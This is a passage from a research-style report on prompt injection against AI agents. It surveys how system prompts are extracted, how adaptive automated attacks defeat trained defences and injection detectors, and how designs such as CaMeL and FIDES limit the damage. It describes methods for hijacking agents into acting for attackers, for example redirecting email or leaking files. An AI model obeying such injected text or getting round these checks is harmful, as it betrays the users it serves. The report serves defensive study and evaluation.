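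Xie and colleagues also tried their most effective descriptions on the real products. They had found these descriptions through searches that used the exact internal prompt and eight sample requests. The descriptions averaged 87% in simulation but 50% on the products, ranging from 34% on Cline to 72% on Trae. The researchers attribute the drop to the vendors' defences and to differences between the simulations and the products. Hidden instructions are unlikely to explain the largest drop, from 95% to 34% on Cline, because Cline's code is public.

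### How designs become known

Many developers publish their agents' designs. Cline is open source, so anyone can read its instructions. Vendors of closed products document their tools and permission settings because customers need that information. According to Xie and colleagues, people also try to obtain coding agents' prompts because they are commercially valuable, and public repositories collect the leaked ones. The related versions in their experiment came from one such repository.

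A model can also reveal its instructions, since they are part of the text it processes. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that reports extraction rates of up to 99.9% on GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Just Ask* (2026) studies extraction from newer models when the attacker knows only that a language model is behind a chat interface and sees only the model's replies.

An extracted prompt is hard to verify without the original. *Just Ask* requires repeated attempts with one technique to produce stable text, and different techniques to produce similar content. This consistency isn't proof, because a model could keep inventing the same plausible instructions. But the QueryIPI results suggest that attackers don't need a perfect copy.

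Attackers can learn much of the rest by observing an agent's behaviour, as they did with Shortwave and Manus. A company's in-house agent is harder to study because outsiders can't open an account, but its design may still be familiar. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), which studies attacks on the stored memories of personal agents, assumes that such agents share enough architecture for an attacker to build a surrogate. The attacker refines a text on the surrogate, then gets one attempt at the victim without knowing its model, its stored memories or any rules the user has added. PackHallu's results make the assumption plausible, at least for coding agents, because its planted text often worked in frameworks the attacker had never queried.

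### Which secrets resemble a key

Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military cryptography in 1883, holds that a system's security should depend on only one secret, the key. The owner of a leaked key can replace it at once because it belongs to one user or one message, but changing a leaked design is slow and expensive because everyone who uses the system shares it.

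By this test, an agent's system prompt, its tool names and any fixed delimiter around untrusted text are part of the design. They are the same in every copy of the product, so a single leak helps an attacker against all its users. The user's contacts and current projects are private, but they make poor keys because outsiders can often guess them and the user can't replace them after a leak.

A random marker is much more like a key. For each request, the framework generates a new random string, puts it before and after any text from outside, and tells the model to treat everything in between as data. Someone who wrote the text earlier could only have included the right closing marker by guessing it. If the marker contains $b$ random bits, one guess is right with probability $2^{-b}$, which is negligible at 128 bits.

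The marker is still weaker than a cryptographic key, because the model only interprets it. With a message authentication code, the recipient's software calculates a tag from the secret key and the message, and rejects the message if the attached tag is different. The message's wording can't make the software skip this comparison. A language model instead processes the marker, the warning and the attacker's text together, and all of them can influence what it does next.

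Let $f$ be the attack success rate when the attacker has guessed the closing marker, and $r$ the rate when the marker is intact. With one guess, the overall rate is

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-b} f + (1 - 2^{-b})\, r$$

A longer random marker makes the first term negligible but doesn't reduce $r$. The fake bill that worked on GPT-5 counts towards $r$ because it didn't need to imitate a closing marker. An approximate imitation, as in agent data injection, also counts because it can succeed while the real marker is intact.

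Xie and colleagues' tests of defences suggest that $r$ can be high. Their descriptions succeeded 87% of the time on undefended simulated agents. Delimiters around the untrusted text reduced this to 74%, and a marker repeated throughout the text reduced it to 52%. Encoding the text had almost no effect (84%).

The researchers appear to have developed the descriptions without these defences in place. If so, the descriptions could have contained the delimiters only by accident, yet they succeeded 74% of the time. Making the delimiters random and secret would then have helped very little. The experiment did not directly test random delimiters, though, and newer models may respect delimiters more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

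Randomness protects better when ordinary software does the checking. The random element identifiers in ChatGPT's Atlas browser stopped the click-redirecting attack. The random suffix on LLMail-Inject's mail tool didn't stop attackers, because the model could fill in the tool's name for them.

A marker must also stay secret from outsiders even though the model can read it. An injection might get the model to repeat the marker in a reply or a tool call. Generating a new marker for each request limits the damage because a leaked marker won't work next time, but the attacker may still be able to use it during the same task.

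### The case for keeping quiet

Secrecy still has practical value, so a developer who has no reason to publish a system prompt is right not to. If Xie and colleagues' averages applied to independent attempts, an attacker would need about five attempts per success without the internal prompt and between one and two with it. Extra attempts take time, and each failure gives someone another chance to notice the attack. An attacker who has only one attempt can't make up for missing knowledge by trying again.

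The argument for secrecy is even stronger for working attack strings. People who couldn't write an injection themselves can copy a finished one, while developers can often learn what to fix from a description of the technique. Dziemian and colleagues therefore published their evaluation software without the attack strings and described the most reusable templates only in general terms. They gave AI companies the attacks on their own models, gave the full data to the UK and US government AI institutes, and offered to run the full benchmark for other researchers.

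Releasing only the 95 Qwen3 VL attacks that failed on every closed model seems a reasonable compromise, but each attack ran only once on each model. Some may work occasionally on those models, and others may work on models that weren't tested.

Other researchers have made different choices about what to publish. Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo with its attacks, arguing that the benefit of a reliable benchmark far outweighs the help it gives attackers. Xie and colleagues published their method but withheld their finished tool descriptions, arguing that developers need to understand an attack to defend against it. They also promised to inform the affected vendors before publishing widely.

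Withholding attacks hinders defenders, because researchers outside the companies and institutes that receive the data can't fully check the results or try new defences on the same attacks. The danger of publishing probably falls with time, as developers train newer models to resist known wording. For example, AgentDyn's standard fixed wording never worked on the six newer models that Yin and colleagues tested. That favours delayed publication over permanent secrecy, although an old string may still work on an agent that nobody has updated.

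### Why secrecy can't be the protection itself

Withholding an attack string doesn't remove the weakness it exploits. Others can find the same weakness, and automated searches make that easier. Similarly, hiding a system prompt makes an injection harder to write but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it follows one.

A developer also can't tell how much protection secrecy is providing at any moment. Let $k$ be the probability that an attacker has obtained a usable version of the internal prompt. On Xie and colleagues' averages, the expected success rate is

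$$0.70k + 0.20(1-k)$$

or 45% if $k$ is one half. But the developer doesn't know $k$. Someone who extracts a prompt has no reason to announce it, and $k$ can only rise over the life of a product unless the developer changes the prompt substantially. Even if $k$ were zero, one attack in five would still succeed.

A test in which the attacker lacks some piece of knowledge can't show that an agent is secure against attackers who have it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who knows the tool names and the agent's general behaviour from one who also knows the defence and writes text to evade it. It treats the results against the second attacker as decisive for any claim of robustness.

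A developer can apply the same rule by giving testers the system prompt, the tool definitions and a description of every defence. The developer would withhold only keys, such as passwords and random values that software checks. A second test without this information would show how much secrecy adds. If the agent is safe only in the second test, its security depends on nobody finding the information.

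## Trained resistance and input filters under adaptive attack

Developers who can't rely on an attacker's ignorance try to make the agent harder to hijack. Many train the model to ignore instructions that arrive in data, and many run a separate detector over the data before the agent reads it. Both defences can work well against wording that defenders have already seen, but they do much worse against an attacker who keeps revising a text until it gets through. Some models from 2026 resist even these attacks fairly well.

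### Training a model to rank its sources

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's input. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's request and tool results. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described how to train a model to follow this ranking. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, and the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranked one. It should then treat an instruction in a stranger's email as part of the email's content.

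This can only work if the model correctly identifies where each piece of text came from. The role confusion experiments showed that writing style can mislead it, so a model may rank its sources properly and still obey an email that sounds like its user.

SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses. Its developers take an ordinary request, plant an injection in the accompanying data, and supply one response that serves the user ($y_w$) and one that obeys the injection ($y_l$). Training makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$. In direct preference optimisation, a common method for learning from such pairs, the model minimises

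$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the input with the injection, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ a constant that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. An earlier method, StruQ, used only the good responses.

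This kind of training helps a great deal against attacks with known wording. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five published attacks in AgentDojo. On average, the attacks succeeded 13.5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a version of the same model with SecAlign-style training. SecOPD, which trains a model to act on poisoned data as it would on clean data, reduced the rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 17.7% to 0.5%. When there was no attack, both trained models' completion rates on ordinary tasks were about ten percentage points lower than those of the original models.

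The same five attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with instruction hierarchy training. The training clearly didn't reliably stop them, but He and colleagues had no version of the model without it for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much it helped.

### Screening text before the agent reads it

A detector examines retrieved text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from Protect AI are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. Each gives a text $x$ a score $s(x)$, and the framework discards the text if $s(x)$ is above a threshold $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text.

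False alarms matter because injections are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches every injection but wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. The agent then loses about 100 harmless emails for every injection it blocks.

DataSentinel and MELON look for an injection's effect on a model. DataSentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret string and ignore the retrieved text, then flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the retrieved text, and MELON blocks it.

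He and colleagues tested all of these except Protect AI's detector with the five published attacks.

| Defence (Qwen3-4B) | Attack success, lowest to highest | Average attack success | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25–46% | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 0–31% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 1–6% | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
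| DataSentinel | 14–34% | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 1–6% | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

PromptGuard stopped two attacks completely, but another succeeded 31% of the time, so even its protection against known wording depends on which wording the attacker copies.

Filters that block attacks can also keep the agent from completing the user's task. Against ChatInject, an attack that imitates chat formatting, PromptGuard cut the success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%. But the agent finished only 16.19% of user tasks, compared with 31.90% under the same attack without the filter. When PromptGuard flags a tool result, it discards the whole result, including the information the user needed. An attacker who only wants to disrupt an agent's work could trigger such a filter on purpose.

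### What fixed attacks leave out

A test with fixed attacks measures whether a defence stops particular texts, often ones similar to its training examples. An attacker needs only one text that gets through. Suppose 1% of an attacker's possible drafts would work. A benchmark with five randomly chosen drafts would record no successes 95% of the time, but an attacker who tried 250 independent drafts would have a 92% chance of finding one that works. Feedback from failed drafts would make the search faster.

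*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. But an automated search found a working injection in 75% of cases, and half of its successes took 58 queries or fewer.

Fixed tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

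### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published or commercial defences in October 2025. These fall into four groups:

- **Changes to the prompt:** Spotlighting, which marks off sections of the input by source; prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text; and RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt.
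- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- **Detectors:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret tests:** DataSentinel and MELON.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten are meant to stop injections.

Developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported 2% on AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack reached 96%. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, and the jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. DataSentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but adaptive attacks evaded it and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

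To test the agent defences, Nasr and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo cases and allowed up to 800 queries per case. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier drafts of the injection using the agent's output, a score from another model, and the detector's score where there was one.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks finished without attack, Gemini |
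|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack uses a single template, whereas a search counts as successful if any of up to 800 drafts works. Some of the gap therefore comes from the extra attempts, but defenders face repeated attempts in practice too.

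Nasr and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt adds no robustness. That fits the results for Gemini but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They also report that results vary considerably between searches, so a repeat might show a smaller reduction.

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent finished. He et al. saw no such loss with PIGuard on Qwen3-4B. Different thresholds might explain the conflict, which makes it hard to predict how many ordinary tasks a new user's agent would fail to finish with the detector on.

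Another way to judge a defence is by how many more queries a successful attack needs. On Gemini, the median successful search needed 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On Llama-3.3-70B, Meta-SecAlign raised the median from 14 to 37. Even the largest of these increases is a short delay for an automated attacker with unrestricted access to the agent.

These results therefore apply more directly to products on which an attacker can practice, such as Shortwave and Manus, than to someone else's private agent. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors, which block some unsophisticated attacks, as one layer of protection.

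Hiding the defence from the attacker helped only a little. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% with a full description of it.

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, and 29 of its scenarios were also tested with an automated search. Participants collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. However, hundreds of people could try each scenario, and the search ran only once on each. Among the three participants who attempted all 29, the best broke about 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

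### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defence

If fixed attacks are too narrow to train on, a developer can use an automated attacker to generate thousands of new ones. He et al. tested whether an attacker that finds more successful injections also produces better training data.

Two automated attackers trained with reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, targeted Qwen3-4B on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the pairs and produced 4,282 successful injections. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and produced 7,132.

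The researchers used reinforcement learning (RL) to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on PISmith's collection and another on RL-Hammer's. They then attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo task pairs, using ChatInject, TAP and Nasr and colleagues' genetic search. Each copy's score is its result against whichever attack did best. PISmith's collection was larger but produced the weaker defence. Attacks hijacked the copy trained on it in 19 of the 40 task pairs (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

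They also used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to copy recorded good behaviour, and repeated both methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The third row shows PIPETTE-Red, their own automated attacker.

| Source of training attacks | Attacks collected, Qwen / Llama | Qwen, RL | Qwen, SFT | Llama, RL | Llama, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 / 1,671 | 11 of 40 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
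| PISmith | 7,132 / 1,783 | 19 of 40 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 / 2,112 | 8 of 40 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

PISmith's collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. If the two Qwen models were equally vulnerable, a gap of eight tasks would occur by chance about one time in ten. The RL-Hammer version also finished fewer ordinary tasks (53 of 97, compared with 59), so it may have resisted some attacks partly because it was less capable. He and colleagues chose the 40 pairs because simple attacks had already worked on them with Qwen3-4B, so these rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across AgentDojo.

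PIPETTE-Red's collection was the largest and produced the best defence in all four comparisons, so size itself wasn't the problem. He and colleagues think PISmith's extra successes mostly repeated a few techniques on more tasks. Both older attackers get some reward for variety, but only for variety in the text. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could earn that reward by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant words.

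Zorz (2026) concludes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor boasts of testing against thousands of successful attacks, buyers can fairly ask how many were the same attack.

### Rewarding techniques the attacker hasn't used

PIPETTE-Red rewards its attacker model for finding new techniques. For each successful injection, a language model writes a general explanation of how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system turns these explanations into vectors and uses dictionary learning, a method for finding a small set of recurring components, to reduce them to 32 techniques. One injection can combine several of these techniques.

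When a new injection succeeds, a grading model checks how fully the techniques in the dictionary explain it. The result is an explainability score (ES) from 0 to 1. The reward for novelty is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{ES} & \text{if the injection succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A reworded version of a familiar attack might have an ES of 0.9 and get a reward of 0.1, while a successful attack with a mostly new technique might have an ES of 0.2 and get a reward of 0.8. Nonsense that fails gets no reward, however original it is. The attacker also gets a separate reward for every success, with twice the weight.

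The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier techniques, so the attacker can't rely on one discovery for long or return to an old one.

He and colleagues used the same score to test their explanation for PISmith's poor result. They built a dictionary from each attacker's collection and measured how well it explained ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red's dictionary reached an ES of about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or declined early in training.

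This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody has compared the grading model's scores with human judgements, and coverage of ChatInject is only one measure of variety. The attackers also differed in how many injections they collected and how they sampled them. He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety was the only cause.

### Checking each action against the user's request

The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent to check in its reasoning, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction or an attempt to change the task, and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. Outside data can supply details for that goal but can't authorise a new one. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the amount can come from the bill, but an instruction in the bill to delete a file should fail the check.

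The agent gets a reward when it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. A judge model also rewards it for making the checks properly. But a single reward for a whole run doesn't show the agent which words led it astray, and an agent that stops at anything suspicious scores no better than one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token $y_j$ the agent writes:

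$$r(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^+, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^-, y_{<j})}$$

Here $H$ is the input with the injection, $y_{<j}$ is the agent's output so far, $z^+$ is an added instruction to ignore the injection, and $z^-$ is an added instruction to obey it. Tokens that are more likely under $z^+$ than under $z^-$ have positive scores, and training reinforces them. This scoring is possible only in training, when the developer knows exactly where the injection is.

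Most of the protection came from training on the attacks, and the checks mainly helped the agent finish its work:

| Qwen3-4B in AgentDojo | ChatInject success | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
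| With the token scores too | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The checks seem to have two weaknesses. The model that runs them also reads the attacker's text, so the text might influence the verdict. Limits enforced by software outside the model don't have this problem. The checks also compare an action with the user's goal, so they might miss a false detail. The fake bill that partly fooled GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests would be hard to reject this way, because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

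### After 250 attempts

The complete PIPETTE system kept the average success rate of the five published attacks below 0.5% on both small models. He and colleagues then ran longer searches against it on three models, using the 40 difficult task pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs the genetic search broke with up to 248 attempts per pair.

| Model | Before further training | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
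|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 40 | 5 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 12 (SecOPD) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | None tested beyond its built-in hierarchy | 4 |

TAP, with up to 250 attempts, broke zero, one and two pairs, respectively, on the PIPETTE versions of these models. The remaining failure rate across both searches was therefore 0–10%.

A stronger attacker would probably do better. He and colleagues distinguish attacks that adapt through feedback from attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and their searches were only of the first kind. They used standard prompts that contained nothing about PIPETTE, and the model writing the attacks had only about 4 billion parameters. Hofer and colleagues found that a stronger attacker model could improve TAP's results severalfold.

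Meta-SecAlign's measured robustness may depend heavily on the attacker. The genetic search in the PIPETTE tests broke it in 12.5% of cases, while Nasr and colleagues' search, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries, reached 96%. The comparison is rough because Nasr and colleagues attacked a 70-billion-parameter version. But the genetic search also broke the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B in only 7 of 40 cases, so either the attack was weak or the model was too limited to carry out many of the attacker's tasks. The results on Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B are better evidence for PIPETTE, because the same search was very effective on those models before the training.

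He and colleagues also ran only one round, in which PIPETTE-Red attacked the original model. A second round against the hardened model could reveal weaknesses that the training had missed or created.

### What developers report for current models

Commercial models have improved considerably since Nasr and colleagues' tests, but published attack success rates depend heavily on the type of agent, the number of attempts and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which show the effect of all three. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

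The table adds more recent results.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Unspecified | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Unspecified | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Unspecified | 20.0% |
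| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per query | Unspecified | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per query | Unspecified | 0.21% |

The Gray Swan figures come from Schneier on Security. On that benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time. The most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, was close to Opus 5, at 2.6%, and Sonnet 5 was at 5.9%.

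Attack success can keep rising well beyond fifteen attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports earlier Gray Swan results in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The Arena's 0.5% rate for the same model is much lower partly because it includes participants' weak drafts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with that result. Attackers who invent new methods can succeed more often than such a sample suggests.

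OpenAI reports that attack success fell 18-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used its attacks in these tests, so part of the improvement may be specific to that attacker. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions.

OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's can also rank the same models differently. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded slightly less often on GPT-5.6 Terra (3.32%) than on Sol (3.77%). On Gray Swan's benchmark, Terra did clearly worse, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for Sol.

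## Designs that limit damage even when the attacker knows them

Training and filters make an agent less likely to obey an injection, but they don't limit what it can do after obeying one. Some designs assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and use ordinary software to restrict what happens next. These restrictions still work when the attacker knows the whole design, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, because the software applies them however the attacker words the injection.

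### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection may not

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argued for such designs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the command has blanks that the database fills with the user's input. The database never executes that input, whatever it contains.

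A language model has no such blanks, because it receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. David C therefore thinks that nobody may ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but with an LLM they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without the LLM.

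The very low attack success rates of some 2026 models don't refute this argument, because they cover only the texts that testers tried, while a parameterised query works against every possible text. But the argument doesn't rule out training a model to be reliable enough for a particular job, and neither does the NCSC's wording ("may never").

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives an agent something close to a parameterised query. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

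1. A planner model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. At this point it has seen no emails, web pages or other outside content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, and the planner never sees their contents.
3. If a step involves understanding text, such as finding an address in an email, the program calls a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
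4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

Let $u$ be the user's request, $T$ the tool descriptions and $d$ the outside data. The planner writes a program $\pi$, and the interpreter runs it:

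$$\pi = \text{Planner}(u, T) \qquad \text{actions} = \text{Run}(\pi, d)$$

An attacker who controls part of $d$ can change the values of variables and influence which branch of the program $\pi$ runs. The attacker can't add an action that $\pi$ doesn't contain, because the planner finished writing $\pi$ before the system read $d$. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. In an ordinary agent, the attacker's text stays in the model's input while the model chooses its next action.

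### An email attack by someone who knows everything

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget to a new accountant, whose address is in an email that arrived this morning. The planner might write:

```
message = find_email("new accountant's address")
address = quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", message)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
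```

The policy allows the mail tool to send a file only to people on that file's list of readers. The attacker knows the program, the policy, both models and the user's request, and has sent an email that the search returns instead of the genuine one.

| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Order the agent to forward the whole mailbox | Nothing. The program has no such step, and the model that reads the order has no tools. |
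| Make the quarantined model return the attacker's address | The program tries to send the budget there, but the policy refuses because the attacker isn't on the list. |
| Make it return the address of a colleague who may read the budget | The budget goes to the wrong colleague. |
| Make it return no address | The task fails. |

The program's structure stops the first attempt, but only the policy stops the second. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5 with the policies off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

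The example shows one drawback of policies. The true address and the false one both come from an email, so they carry similar tags, which don't show which address is correct. The policy can only check whether the recipient may read the budget. If nobody has added the new accountant to the list, the policy will block the genuine message too.

A false statement in the body of a message is harder to stop. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a summary of the morning's emails to the manager, and types in the manager's address. An attacker can put a false deadline into the summary by emailing the user, and the manager is allowed to read it. A policy against sending any text derived from outside emails would prevent this, but it would also block the summary the user asked for.

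CaMeL also relies on the planner's inputs being trustworthy. If the planner reads a poisoned rule file, as in PackHallu, or a malicious tool description, as in QueryIPI, the attacker can influence the program itself. The same applies when users paste an attacker's text into their requests.

### What CaMeL costs

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL was much more secure than tool filtering, Spotlighting or prompt sandwiching when its developers tested it on AgentDojo, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Other researchers who later reran the tests found a larger drop.

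*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%) without an attack, and the user's task in 195 of the 629 attack cases (31%). *SecureClaw*'s own rival defence completed 59 (61%) and 356 (57%), respectively. An undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks in Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, but this comparison is rough because the two tests weren't matched.

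Many of the failures seem to come from models that write poor programs. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases on MiniMax-M2.7 in which CaMeL blocked the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them (84%), the agent stopped after at most two tool calls, usually having fetched the information but not done what the user had asked. Some of CaMeL's low attack success rate in such tests therefore comes from agents that do very little, so its structure is better evidence of its security than the number of failed attacks.

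It also requires more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

The drop in completed tasks may shrink as models get better at writing programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the drop tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

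### Labels instead of a complete plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner choose one action at a time. FIDES labels each piece of data by how far the agent can trust it and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Chloe another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

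The planner's context also has a label, which combines the labels of every message in it:

$$\ell(\text{context}) = \ell(m_1) \sqcup \ell(m_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(m_n)$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means taking the least strict label that covers both sides. One untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, and a policy can then block any consequential call, such as sending mail to an outside address.

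This rule would stop most useful work if it applied to every email. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variable names. If the planner needs information about the contents, a quarantined model can provide it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. This format leaves no room for an injected instruction, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

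FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies, but without policy checks, practical attacks got past all the planners Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. It completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner when the checks were off, so its advantage seems to come from working better under restrictions.

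Costa and colleagues also define which tasks a planner can complete without seeing any data. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the outside data is $d$, and $D$ the set of possible data. The task is data-independent if one sequence works in every case:

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Sending today's schedule to a manager can qualify because the steps don't depend on the schedule's contents, but completing today's items in a to-do app can't, because each item may need a different tool. CaMeL's branches and FIDES's fixed-format questions cover some cases in between. But if the user wants the agent to do whatever a document requires, the document has to influence the agent's actions, so anyone who can edit the document can influence them too.

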